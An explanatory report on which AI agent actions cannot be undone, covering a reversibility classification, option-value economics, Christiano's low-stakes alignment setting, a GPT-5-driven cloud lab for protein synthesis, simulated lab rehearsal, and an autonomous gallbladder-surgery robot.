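# Work that requires irreversible actions, and its share of what AI agents do

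## What makes an action irreversible, and when work requires one

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act. It edits files, runs database commands, sends email, places orders, and in some laboratories and warehouses moves machinery. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Much of this work can be undone, because somebody can rewrite the draft, rerun the calculation or restore yesterday's copy of the file. But some actions have effects that nobody can fully reverse. The last millilitre of a patient's blood sample can't be recovered once a machine has mixed it with reagent, a mistaken cut in living tissue still leaves a wound, and a good applicant who was sent a rejection letter in error may have taken another job by the time anyone notices.

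An irreversible action is one whose effects the actor cannot fully undo with the authority and means it has. The point of commitment is the step after which the actor can no longer restore the earlier state. Rehearsal is anything the actor can try before that step, such as drafts, simulations and dry runs. AI safety researchers care about irreversible actions because much of their practice is watching a system, correcting its mistakes and training it on the corrections, which works best when no single mistake does much harm. Economists studied a similar problem half a century ago, when they asked whether to build on wilderness that nobody could later restore. Their answer, roughly, was to wait if waiting will teach you something, and it also applies to agents, with one large exception.

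### Three conditions for putting things back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November 2026 preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. First, someone must have recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action. Second, the actor must be able to restore that state alone, with permissions it already holds. Third, no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. People tend to apply a looser test, treating an action as reversible if the command has an undo button.

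An action can be undone only if all of these conditions hold. If an agent overwrites a column of salaries, the audit log may list every old figure, but the agent may lack permission to write to the table again. If payroll has run overnight, the bank has already paid the wrong amounts, and correcting the table doesn't reverse those payments.

Whether an action is irreversible also depends on who is trying to undo it. An agent may be unable to undo a deletion that an administrator with access to the backups could reverse in ten minutes. Waghmare and Sufi use "principal" for the actor whose powers count. Their scheme sorts tool calls into five classes and assumes that each call succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover tools that malfunction.

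| Class | What recovery takes | Default for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes no outside state | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, leads to an equivalent that the principal accepts | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
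| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process, or effort without a known limit | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi use "irreversible" only for R4. Under the broader definition above, R2 and R3 are also irreversible because the agent cannot fully restore what was there, although both have a remedy.

Backups don't help with the condition on outsiders. An agent can delete a message from a public channel, but the people who read it still know what it said, so every intended delivery of content to outsiders counts as R4 under the scheme, even if the agent can easily delete the stored copy. Incidental notices are harder to classify. If changing a calendar entry also sends an automatic email to six people, the rating depends only on whether the agent can restore the entry. Waghmare and Sufi admit that a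 reviewer who counted every such notice would rate more actions as irreversible, and they leave the boundary open.

The conditions hold up well as a definition, but the accompanying ratings of particular tools deserve less trust. Waghmare and Sufi drafted those ratings with AI help, and the only reviewer so far is one of the two. That reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, and even so matched the draft in only about half of the cases.

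Their small experiments are more persuasive, because they show ordinary undo commands failing in ways a user would not expect. In Git, the program most programmers use to track versions of their code, the documented way to undo a commit restored the files but lost the markers of a pending merge. When someone closed and reopened a browser tab, Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text typed into a rich editor.

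Other people's later work is the biggest obstacle to reversing an action. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the whole file from a copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four test files, this brought back the original bytes but erased the second writer's change. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later change. Where the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. An agent can therefore pass the point of commitment without taking any further action, because a colleague has built on its edit.

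### Restoration and compensation

Compensation is a later act, such as a refund or a printed correction, that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi found a very mild case in SQLite, a small database program. When an agent creates a table with automatic numbering and then deletes it, an empty bookkeeping table stays behind. The earlier state is not exactly restored, but hardly anyone would mind, because the difference is small and its effect is clearly limited.

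A refund often doesn't undo the harm an action caused. If an agent cancels a traveller's booking by mistake, the traveller can get the fare back and still miss a wedding. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the existence of a refund or delete command doesn't show that all the consequences are bounded. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar point about the law. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he writes that a loss is irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when the available remedy is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. This makes compensation hard to automate, because an agent can verify that the money arrived, but only the customer knows whether it settled the matter, and the customer may not reply.

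### Required and accidental irreversibility

A laboratory robot uses up the last of a tissue sample in a test, and an office agent deletes a file that had no backup. Neither the sample nor the file can be recovered, and the two cases look alike under the three conditions because nobody has a copy of the earlier state.

Work requires an irreversible action when it has no value until someone takes that action. For example, a test that uses up a tissue sample gives no result unless somebody uses the tissue. The irreversibility is accidental when someone could have done the same job reversibly. Tidying a folder doesn't require destroying the only copy of a file, and if that happens, the loss is permanent only because there was no backup.

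Saving information beforehand can't restore the tissue, but in one of the database experiments in *Can You Undo It?*, it was enough to take a write command out of the irreversible class. The registry puts SQLite's write command in R4 because the change is final by the time the call returns, and a rollback sent afterwards has no open transaction to cancel. When Waghmare and Sufi saved the old values first, a reverse update restored them, even when someone had since edited another row. If someone had changed the same row, the reverse update matched nothing and left the newer value alone.

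An estimate of how much agent work is irreversible will be too high if it counts accidental irreversibility along with the required kind. The accidental part should shrink as companies get better at backups. The required part can change too, because what a piece of work requires depends on the methods available at the time. If someone develops a scan that gives the same answer as a destructive tissue test, the work no longer requires using up the tissue.

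Work that needs an irreversible act does not always need the agent to perform it, because a person can often take the last step. An agent can draft a contract, compare the clauses and flag an unusual one, then leave the signing to a person, whose signature is just as binding. The rule for R4 allows this, since it bars the agent from acting alone and lets a person authorise the act.

Handing the last step to a person takes time and attention, and someone who approves forty such requests in a morning will probably read the fortieth less carefully than the first. Waghmare and Sufi have no data on this. They counted the points in recorded runs where their policy would have stopped to ask, so we don't know what people would have answered or whether their answers would have been good. In some work there is also no time to ask, as when a car is already in the junction.

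### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when to take an action that can't be undone, using the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Twenty years later, Dixit and Pindyck wrote a book on the same question for firms that sink money into plant and equipment. Both works start from the observation that waiting keeps a choice open, and that an open choice has a value one can calculate, called option value.

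Suppose an irreversible act gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so it is better than never acting. But if the outcome can be known next month, someone who waits can act only if the news is good. Before accounting for the delay, waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. The extra 40 comes from avoiding a 0.4 chance of losing 100. Waiting is better as long as a month's delay reduces its value by less than 40.

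Waiting is worth more here only because the action is irreversible. If everything could be restored after bad news, acting now would also be worth 60, and there would be no reason to wait. Compensation reduces the advantage of waiting but doesn't remove it. If a payment of 30 fully compensates for the loss, acting now is worth 60 − 0.4 × 30 = 48, which is 12 less than waiting.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year it will sell permanently for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 percent interest, the factory is worth $300 net if the firm builds now. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth $386, so being able to wait is worth $86. Investing "kills" this option, in Pindyck's word, so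 the firm should count the option's value as a cost of investing. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting a year would outweigh the protection against a price fall. The firm also has no option to lose if it must invest now or never, because a rival is about to enter or a patent is about to lapse.

The literature has two definitions of option value, which people often confuse. Traeger (2013) compares them in *What's the Option?*. The Arrow–Fisher version, which economists call quasi-option value, assumes the decision-maker has already postponed, and subtracts the value of postponing without learning from the value of postponing with learning. In the example that is 60 − 20 = 40, because someone who postpones and learns nothing faces the same gamble, still worth 20. The OECD defines quasi-option value more simply as the value of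 the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Dixit and Pindyck take the value of the best plan when waiting and learning are possible and subtract the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. That also gives 60 − 20 = 40.

The Dixit–Pindyck value and the quasi-option value differ when delay greatly reduces the payoff. If waiting reduces the payoff by 50, waiting is worth 10 and acting now is worth 20, so one should act now. The Dixit–Pindyck value drops to zero, but the quasi-option value is still 40, because the information would be just as useful to someone who had waited, even though waiting was a mistake. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that one should wait.

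Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend a version of this point against Freeman, an economist who thought he had shown that quasi-option value could be negative. They reply that he had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility is not in itself a reason to leave something undone. It lowers the benefits, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

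### When only acting brings the information

The argument so far assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. In dependent learning, the act produces the information. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, showed in 1984 that this weakens the case for holding back. Fisher and Hanemann accept the point without working through the algebra. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds oil in commercial quantities.

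Pindyck (1992), *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, considers projects such as nuclear power plants and new drugs, whose difficulty is unknown until the work is done. In one example, a first phase costs $1. Half the time that completes the project, and half the time it needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project pays $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so on the usual calculation the firm expects to lose 20 cents and should not invest. But the firm can abandon the project after the first phase if it needs the second. It then pays $1 for an even chance of $2.80, an expected gain of 40 cents, so it should start. Waiting has no value, because the firm learns about the cost only by investing.

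Pindyck contrasts this with a project that pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but will cost $2 or $4 next year because the price of materials is changing. Starting now yields 20 cents, while waiting to see next year's price yields an expected 60 cents. Both projects are irreversible and have uncertain costs, and the advice is opposite only because the information about cost comes from a different source in each.

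The same change reverses the conclusion about the earlier gamble. If only acting reveals whether it gains or loses 100, waiting a month leaves the act worth 20, minus the loss from the delay. But if one can do a tenth of it first, that trial has an expected value of 2. With probability 0.6 the trial goes well and one does the other nine tenths, which adds 0.6 × 90 = 54. The plan is therefore worth 56, nearly as much as waiting for free information, and the most one can lose is 10. A small trial is still irreversible, as the exploratory well is, but it commits one to much less.

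The trial's usefulness depends on how much a small one reveals, and the figure of 56 assumes that developing a tenth of the resource reveals everything. Freeman made the same assumption, and Fisher and Hanemann objected that the policy conclusions depend on it. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume more realistically that developing more makes learning more likely, just as drilling deeper is more likely to settle the question. They define the testing value as the gain from being able to learn this way, beyond any information that arrives by itself, and find that it often favours developing part of the resource.

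Under their assumption, a trial covering a fraction *f* of the work has only a probability *f* of giving the answer. If one goes ahead with the rest when the trial gives no answer, the plan is worth 20 + 40*f*(1 − *f*). Trying a tenth of the work first makes the plan worth 23.6, only slightly more than the 20 from doing all the work without a trial. The best trial covers half the work, and the plan is then worth only 30.

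Some acts can't be divided into smaller steps. Nobody can sign a tenth of a contract, and a trial on one patient may teach little about the next. The choice is then whether to go ahead or stay out, informed by whatever can be learned from rehearsal. Fisher and Hanemann rightly ask whether acting is the only source of information. In their own field they thought it usually wasn't, since researchers can study a forest's medicinal plants without felling the forest. Pindyck likewise notes that an engineering study can sometimes narrow the range of costs before construction starts. An agent that can learn the same thing from a simulation or a dry run doesn't have to act to learn it, so it benefits from waiting. If the simulation is poor and only the real reaction reveals the yield, waiting teaches the agent nothing, and the sensible course is to run a small batch.

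### Irreversible and low-stakes

Small trials work because each one puts little at risk and the next can use its result. Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has defined a formal setting based on much the same idea. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that we care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

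Formally, an AI system receives *T* inputs in sequence and decides on an output for each. The number ρ is an upper limit on how much the choice of output in any one decision can change expected utility, assuming the system behaves as an aligned one would from then on. The number *k* is the retraining delay, meaning that the developers can train the system on everything up to decision *t* before it has to make decision *t* + *k*. The goal is a total utility within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor".

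The product ρ*k* is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it. The permitted shortfall grows with √*T*, while the total value at stake grows with *T*, so the shortfall becomes a smaller share of the total the longer the system runs. If ρ is 1, *k* is 100 and the constant is 1, the permitted shortfall after 10,000 decisions is 10,000, which is everything at stake, so nothing is guaranteed. After a million decisions it is 100,000, or 10% of the total, and after a hundred million it is 1%.

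The √*T* comes from the theory of online learning. For well-behaved (convex) problems, mathematicians can prove that the standard training method keeps the total shortfall, summed over all decisions, within such a bound. They have no proof for neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold, since whatever stops training from finding the best model also limits the aligned model used for comparison. He also assumes an objective that scores each decision correctly, and he regards finding one as the main remaining difficulty. In this setting, developers don't need to foresee every strange situation. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, they retrain it, and the resulting shortfall stays small.

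That claim covers cases where ρ*k* is small, and the obvious place to look for exceptions is work that requires irreversible actions. Retraining improves later decisions but doesn't fix earlier ones. If an error takes two years to show, developers have nothing to train on until then, so the relevant delay is closer to two years than to the length of a training run. The share of agents' economically important work that requires irreversible actions therefore directly affects how far developers can rely on correcting mistakes afterwards, and how much has to be right the first time.

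Irreversible work need not follow that pattern, though. If a laboratory splits one batch of cells into a thousand identical tubes and a robot spoils one, nobody can restore that tube, but the loss is only the price of a tube. If the tube holds the only tissue left from a patient who has died, the same robot movement has a very different ρ. Conversely, an action with a good remedy can do serious harm before the remedy arrives, as Waghmare and Sufi observe.

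The number of decisions matters as well as the size of each possible loss. If agents running on one model together make 1,000 decisions an hour and the model is retrained once a day, *k* is 24,000. If each decision can permanently lose a dollar, ρ*k* is $24,000. Most companies could absorb that, but losses that no one could see would be a more serious problem. Christiano accepts that a world in which every decision is low-stakes could still go badly wrong, deteriorating through many small changes that people do not understand.

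## Laboratory experiments: GPT-5 and the Ginkgo cloud laboratory

To find out what a mixture does, someone usually has to make it, and nobody can separate the ingredients afterwards. Laboratory work therefore requires many irreversible actions, most of them tiny. In February 2026 OpenAI, which makes the GPT language models, and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, published *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues. GPT-5 designed the experiments, choosing tens of thousands of mixtures for robots to make in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, which people operate remotely through software.

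In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls such a system a self-driving laboratory. It selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain, and uses each batch of results to choose the next experiments. King traces the design to Eve, a robot from 2015 that screened compounds for early drug discovery.

GPT-5's task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which a laboratory breaks cells open and uses the machinery inside them to make protein. The reaction mixture contains the cell extract (the lysate, here from *E. coli* bacteria), DNA that encodes the wanted protein, and many salts, amino acids and energy sources. These ingredients interact, so the effect of changing one is hard to predict. The test protein was a green fluorescent protein, whose brightness shows how much of it the reaction has made. A group at Northwestern University had set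 the previous record in August 2025, with ingredients costing $698 per gram of protein.

### One plate

GPT-5 designed one 384-well plate at a time. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies each, and the other wells held controls and samples of known concentration for calibration. GPT-5 wrote each design as a data file, which a program checked against a schema, a set of rules about layout, controls, number of copies, reagents in stock and permitted volumes. Some designs failed this check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as each round needed. In the early rounds, a second language model acting as a senior scientist then ranked the designs that had passed.

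Up to this point the whole experiment is a file that is very easy to change. Ginkgo's software then turns the design into instructions for the robots, which build each 20-microlitre reaction in stages. One machine puts 2 microlitres of buffer into every well. A second uses sound waves to add droplets of the ingredients that GPT-5 is varying, which have 11 microlitres of room. A third adds 2 microlitres of DNA solution. Finally, 5 microlitres of lysate go in and the machine shakes the plate for 30 seconds.

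Dispensing is the irreversible step, but the loss from a mistake grows with each stage. In the recipe that set the previous record, lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost, and the robots add them last. If someone noticed a mistake before the DNA went in, the laboratory would lose less than a tenth of the ingredients' value.

After the lysate is added, a plate reader checks that it and the calibration samples are present. This check is too late to save the mixture, but it can prevent a wasted day of incubation. The reactions usually incubate at 30°C for 20 hours, or up to 30 hours when the laboratory is busy. The robots then dilute them and measure their brightness, and GPT-5 receives the protein yields. According to Scientific American, GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments. A mistake in a plate's design therefore shows up about a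 day after the robots mix the plate, if it affects the yield enough for someone to notice.

GPT-5 made most of these commitments itself. Smith and colleagues describe automatic checks on its designs before they reached the robots, but they don't describe a person routinely approving each plate. Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol, and GPT-5 could only fill in the recipe, so it could spoil the contents of a plate but couldn't control a robot arm.

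### Six rounds

Smith and colleagues number the six rounds from 0 to 5. The costs in this table are estimates for the test wells alone, based on the price of the previous record's recipe.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | Ingredients | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | $1,530 | GPT-5 had no earlier results or examples |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | $330 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | $670 | Extra reagents, many at GPT-5's suggestion |
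| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | $500 | Internet access, analysis tools, the Northwestern paper, better DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | $650 | Much the same approach as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | $1,340 | An expert rubric for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

The early plates were too noisy for GPT-5 to learn much from them. Four copies of the same mixture on the same plate gave yields with a standard deviation of more than 40% of their average. The average of four such wells is uncertain by about 20%, so a mixture that was 10% better than another was hard to distinguish from one that had scored higher by chance. GPT-5 pointed out the problem in its laboratory notes, and people diluted some stock solutions so that the droplet machine could measure them more accurately. To reduce precipitation, they also replaced one ingredient with a different form and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline. The typical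 standard deviation fell to 17% of the average, which reduces the uncertainty of a four-well average to about 8.5%.

People also bought the extra reagents, prepared and loaded the materials, and improved the DNA and the lysate after round 2. Performance jumped most in round 3, when GPT-5 first had the better ingredients, the internet and the Northwestern paper together. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that this makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the model.

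By the end, the cost had fallen 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein, and the titer (the grams of protein in each litre of reaction) had risen 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04. At these figures, a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the old one. The mixture therefore became about 23% cheaper, and the rest of the saving came from getting more protein out of each litre.

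Those winning figures come from 2-millilitre tubes, which people filled by hand. The tubes let in more oxygen than the plates do, and reactions in them yield far more. The mixture that cost $422 per gram in tubes made only 0.29 grams per litre in a 384-well plate. Another of the six finalists had the highest average in the plates, 0.78, but came fifth on cost in the tubes. Some of that difference may be noise, since the 0.78 had a standard deviation of 0.58. Even so, the plate tests served as a trial run for the tubes and did not predict the tube results very accurately.

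The result is also narrow. When the team used one of the finalist mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared on a standard gel, though another test detected nine. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that $422 covers the ingredients, not the full cost of manufacturing. Ginkgo was already selling the improved mixture.

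The published totals are inconsistent. The separate rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures. The paper's results section gives 480 plates but 29,527 mixtures, while its discussion section and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), give over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. Neither document explains the difference. Mixtures repeated across rounds can't account for the 29,527, because removing repeats would make the total smaller than the sum of the rounds, not larger. The discussion also gives almost 150,000 data points, which matches 480 plates at 312 data points each (149,760) but not 580, so 480 is probably the better figure for the main experiment.

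### What a spoiled plate costs

The previous record's mixture costs $1,676 a litre, so a 20-microlitre reaction uses about 3 cents of ingredients, and the 312 test wells on a plate use about $10. Ingredients cost about $1,500 for round 0, which had the most plates, and about $1,300 for round 5, which tested the most mixtures. The total for all 480 plates was about $5,000. These estimates leave out labour, instrument time, the control wells and the plastic plates, so the true cost was higher. It also varied by recipe.

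Smith and colleagues found basic design flaws in two plates, but only after the robots had run them. On one, GPT-5 had tried to override the fixed 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the reactions came out larger than 20 microlitres. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent this. On the other, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Of the listed ingredients, the wells received only glucose and ribose, and they made no protein. Two plates in 480 is a low rate, but it includes only flaws that somebody noticed, so it excludes any plate that ran normally but tested something slightly different from what GPT-5 intended.

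Nobody could recover the ingredients from those two plates. But the laboratory still had the design files and most of the stock, and could make another plate in a day for about $10. A spoiled plate is therefore compensable (class R2) under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme.

If each of the 480 plates had held a different patient's only biopsy, the same two mistakes would have used up two patients' samples without producing any results, and the loss would be in class R4.

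An irreplaceable sample also rules out learning through large numbers of tests, as GPT-5 did. If a biopsy yields enough tissue for twenty tests and each mixture is tested four times, a laboratory can try only five mixtures. Ginkgo's team discovered its dispensing problem by running plates with 312 test wells each, and a single plate would have needed more than 15 times that much tissue. The laboratory therefore has to get the dispensing right on another material first, and a person has good reason to approve the final run.

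Christiano's product ρ*k* gives a rough measure of what was at stake at Ginkgo. If ρ is the $10 of ingredients on a plate and *k* is the number of plates GPT-5 designs before it sees any results, the product is at most about $1,500, even if GPT-5 designed all of round 0 blind. The work was therefore irreversible but low-stakes, at least as far as the ingredients go. The $1,500 limit applies even though OpenAI didn't retrain the model between rounds and GPT-5 only read the new data. Smith and colleagues add that experiments on this scale produce enough data for reinforcement learning, which would mean training a model directly on the results.

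A replacement plate is never exactly the same as the original, though. In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey laboratories that work with gels, polymers and similar materials. Instruments drift, reagents differ between lots, liquids clog the equipment or set too early, and the same recipe can give different results depending on how the laboratory processes it. Some multi-stage procedures have delayed, irreversible effects. Chen and colleagues regard failures as unavoidable but often informative. The oversized reactions at Ginkgo are a small example, since they led to a better schema.

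### What a laboratory can rehearse

The schema at Ginkgo checked whether the robots could run a design, but it could not check whether the design was good, because no available simulation could predict how much protein a new mixture would make. The only way to find out was to mix it. Waiting would not have provided that information, just as the costs of the projects Pindyck describes become clear only through investment. Rehearsal can still remove mistakes unrelated to the chemistry.

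Much of the published evidence on rehearsal comes from simulated laboratories. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, tested an agent that turns a scientist's plain-language request into a complete protocol. It got the protocol right on the first attempt in 97% of 65 trials. In one of the failures, the agent left out the first step, so the robot would have mixed colours without fetching a beaker. The system checks that the devices exist and that the values are within their permitted ranges, but a protocol with a missing step can pass these checks. The mistake had no consequences in the simulation. The system lets the agent read data freely but asks the user to approve every operation that changes anything.

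*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, October 2026) describes VERID, a system built by Google researchers that keeps a running software model of every container, liquid level and pipette tip on a real laboratory robot's deck. The agent, which ran on a preview of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, writes its own robot commands, so it has more ways to do damage than GPT-5 had at Ginkgo. VERID runs the commands on a copy of the software model before the robot moves. In one case, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of liquid at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID rejected the move, and the agent used seven tips instead.

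The simulator also made it easier to recover from a breakdown. When communication failed during work on the fourth of four dyes, VERID still had a record of what the robot had done to the first three. The agent resumed from the fault without using fresh material to repeat the earlier steps.

VERID's simulator tracks volumes, distances and times, and it missed errors that depend on how liquids behave. In one test the agent had to dilute dyes of four colours, halving the concentration at each step. For three of the colours, the concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 per step. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator then watched video taken from the side and saw that dense dye was settling at the bottom of the wells and that some of the pipette tips were blocked because they were pressing against the floor. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed through the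 full depth of the liquid, and the average factors rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

All of these tests used food colouring and water. This may be the most useful kind of rehearsal for work on an irreplaceable sample, because the robot makes real movements with real liquid and a mistake wastes only coloured water. It doesn't fully reproduce the real task, though, because a protein mixture flows differently. Ginkgo chose its dispensing machines partly according to how thick each ingredient was.

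Delley and colleagues also compared agents that had to commit to a whole plate at once with agents that could look at their results between batches. Each agent had to work out the composition of four unknown dye mixtures using one 96-well plate and a camera. Scores measure distance from the true answer, so lower is better. On the first challenge, the batch agent scored 85 and the all-at-once agent scored 205. On the second, the batch agent did worse, scoring 307 against 142. It had added concentrated dye that was too dark for the camera, and its answers got worse as it went on. But it worked out what had gone wrong and left notes. A successor that inherited those notes scored 58, while the all-at-once agent's successor scored 162.

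Each of those scores is an average over only four mixtures, so the exact values don't mean much. The scores fit the earlier argument for small trials, but a trial's results help only if the agent reads them correctly.

### What a measurement leaves unchecked

Physical experiments have an advantage over most other work that agents do, because their results don't depend on what the agent writes. If a mixture makes no protein, the well won't glow, however confident the agent's report is. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, argue that a laboratory test is a stronger check on an agent's claims than a system that only grades its own output. King makes the related point that nature may be hard to understand but isn't trying to deceive anyone.

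But the glow shows only how much protein is there, not why. In round 5, reactions that contained spermidine, a cheap natural compound, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 explained that compounds of this kind stabilise DNA and RNA and help the protein-making machinery to work. That may well be right, though Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but in need of further experiments. The comparison alone can't confirm the explanation, because GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine, and those mixtures may have differed in other ways. Reactions with adenosine also had about twice the median yield of those without, and one of the six finalists contained both compounds. To separate the two effects, someone would have to change one ingredient and hold the rest constant.

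This problem is older than GPT-5. In 2023 A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for new materials, reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics then questioned how it had identified the crystalline compounds in its powders, and therefore which compounds it had made. Ding and colleagues conclude from the dispute that success in such a laboratory depends on trustworthy identification. A misidentified compound can go unnoticed for much longer than a failed reaction, because the error comes to light only when somebody examines the interpretation.

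In one of the Google experiments, the agent traced a measurement error to the seven pipette channels it had used to mix a trough of dye, although the unused eighth channel had looked faulty. Channel 8 gave readings 28% to 47% lower than expected, and repeating the measurement would have given the same pattern every time. The agent instead ran a controlled test. With dry tips, all eight channels agreed. When it mixed the trough with channels 2 to 8 and left channel 1 dry, the low reading moved to channel 1. In the original measurement, the seven mixing channels had carried extra dye on the inside of their tips and delivered about 41% too much, so only channel 8's readings were correct.

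## Physical operations: robotic surgery, driving and warehouse work

A surgeon who cuts the wrong tube in a patient's abdomen can't start over, whereas Ginkgo could replace a spoiled plate in a day. But a surgeon or a robot can repeat most of the movements in an operation if they go wrong. Gallbladder removal is a good case for separating the repeatable movements from the rest, because researchers have split one part of it into 17 steps and trained a robot to do them all.

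To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips the cystic duct and the cystic artery shut, then cuts them. Surgeons in the United States perform this operation more than 750,000 times a year (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*). In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a research version of the da Vinci, a surgical robot that surgeons normally steer by hand, to do the clipping and cutting. The robot finished every step without a person taking over on eight pig gallbladders that were outside the body and new to it.

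### Two cuts in seventeen steps

The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls, which separates the two tubes. It puts three clips on the left tube, usually the duct, and moves back after each one so that a person can load the next. It then cuts the tube between the second and third clips, and repeats these steps on the right tube, usually the artery. In a patient, two clips on each tube would stay in the body to seal the cut end.

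| Kind of step | Number | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the gallbladder | 1 | Open the gripper and try again |
| Place a clip | 6 | Reposition the applier, but only until the clip latches |
| Cut a tube | 2 | Reposition the scissors, but only until they close |
| Move back to the starting position | 8 | Move again |

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robot programs in computer-generated video, counts a clip as placed when the applier opens again and the clip stays on the tube. That is also roughly the point of commitment. A surgeon may be able to remove a misplaced clip with another instrument, but the clip will already have squeezed the tissue. A surgeon can only repair a wrong cut. This report counts that repair as compensation, and a repaired duct can narrow years later.

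Mistakes in these steps become apparent at very different speeds. A badly clipped artery bleeds at once. A loosely clipped duct may leak bile for days before the patient feels ill. An operation in which the wrong duct is neatly clipped and cut can look successful until the patient develops jaundice.

### How the robot corrects itself

In robotics, a policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. SRT-H has two policies. The high-level policy uses camera images to produce a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". It also sets a flag that selects which instruction goes to the low-level policy, which turns that instruction into movements of the robot's arms. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the high-level policy runs every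 three seconds, and the low-level policy plans about two seconds of motion at a time.

In tests, the high-level policy predicted the right task 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. That rate would be alarming if corrections couldn't be revised, but a wrong one usually delays the work by a few seconds, because the policy checks again and can issue another.

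The *SRT-H* project page has videos of three of these corrections. In one, the gripper misses the gallbladder and tries again. In another, the clip applier overshoots the tube and moves back. In the third, the applier goes around both tubes, and the high-level policy redirects it to one. All three corrections happened before any irreversible action. If the applier had closed a latching clip around both tubes, an instruction to move the gripper would not have fixed the mistake.

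Almost all the training data also come from before that point. Two research assistants steered the robot through each step many times on the same tissue, using clips that could not latch and scissors that they did not fully close. Only the last demonstration of each clip or cut was real. Hansen and colleagues collected more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladders. Each gallbladder took six clips and two cuts, so at most 272 demonstrations, or about 1.5%, included the irreversible act. For the cutting steps, the team later edited the recorded movements so that the scissors appeared to close.

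This works because closing a pair of scissors is easy. The hard part is getting them to the right place, which people can rehearse as often as they like. The assistants also made recordings that deliberately began with the instruments in the wrong position, so that the robot had examples of how to recover.

Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight without a failure. Small failure rates also compound over long procedures. If each of the 17 steps independently succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 84% of the time.

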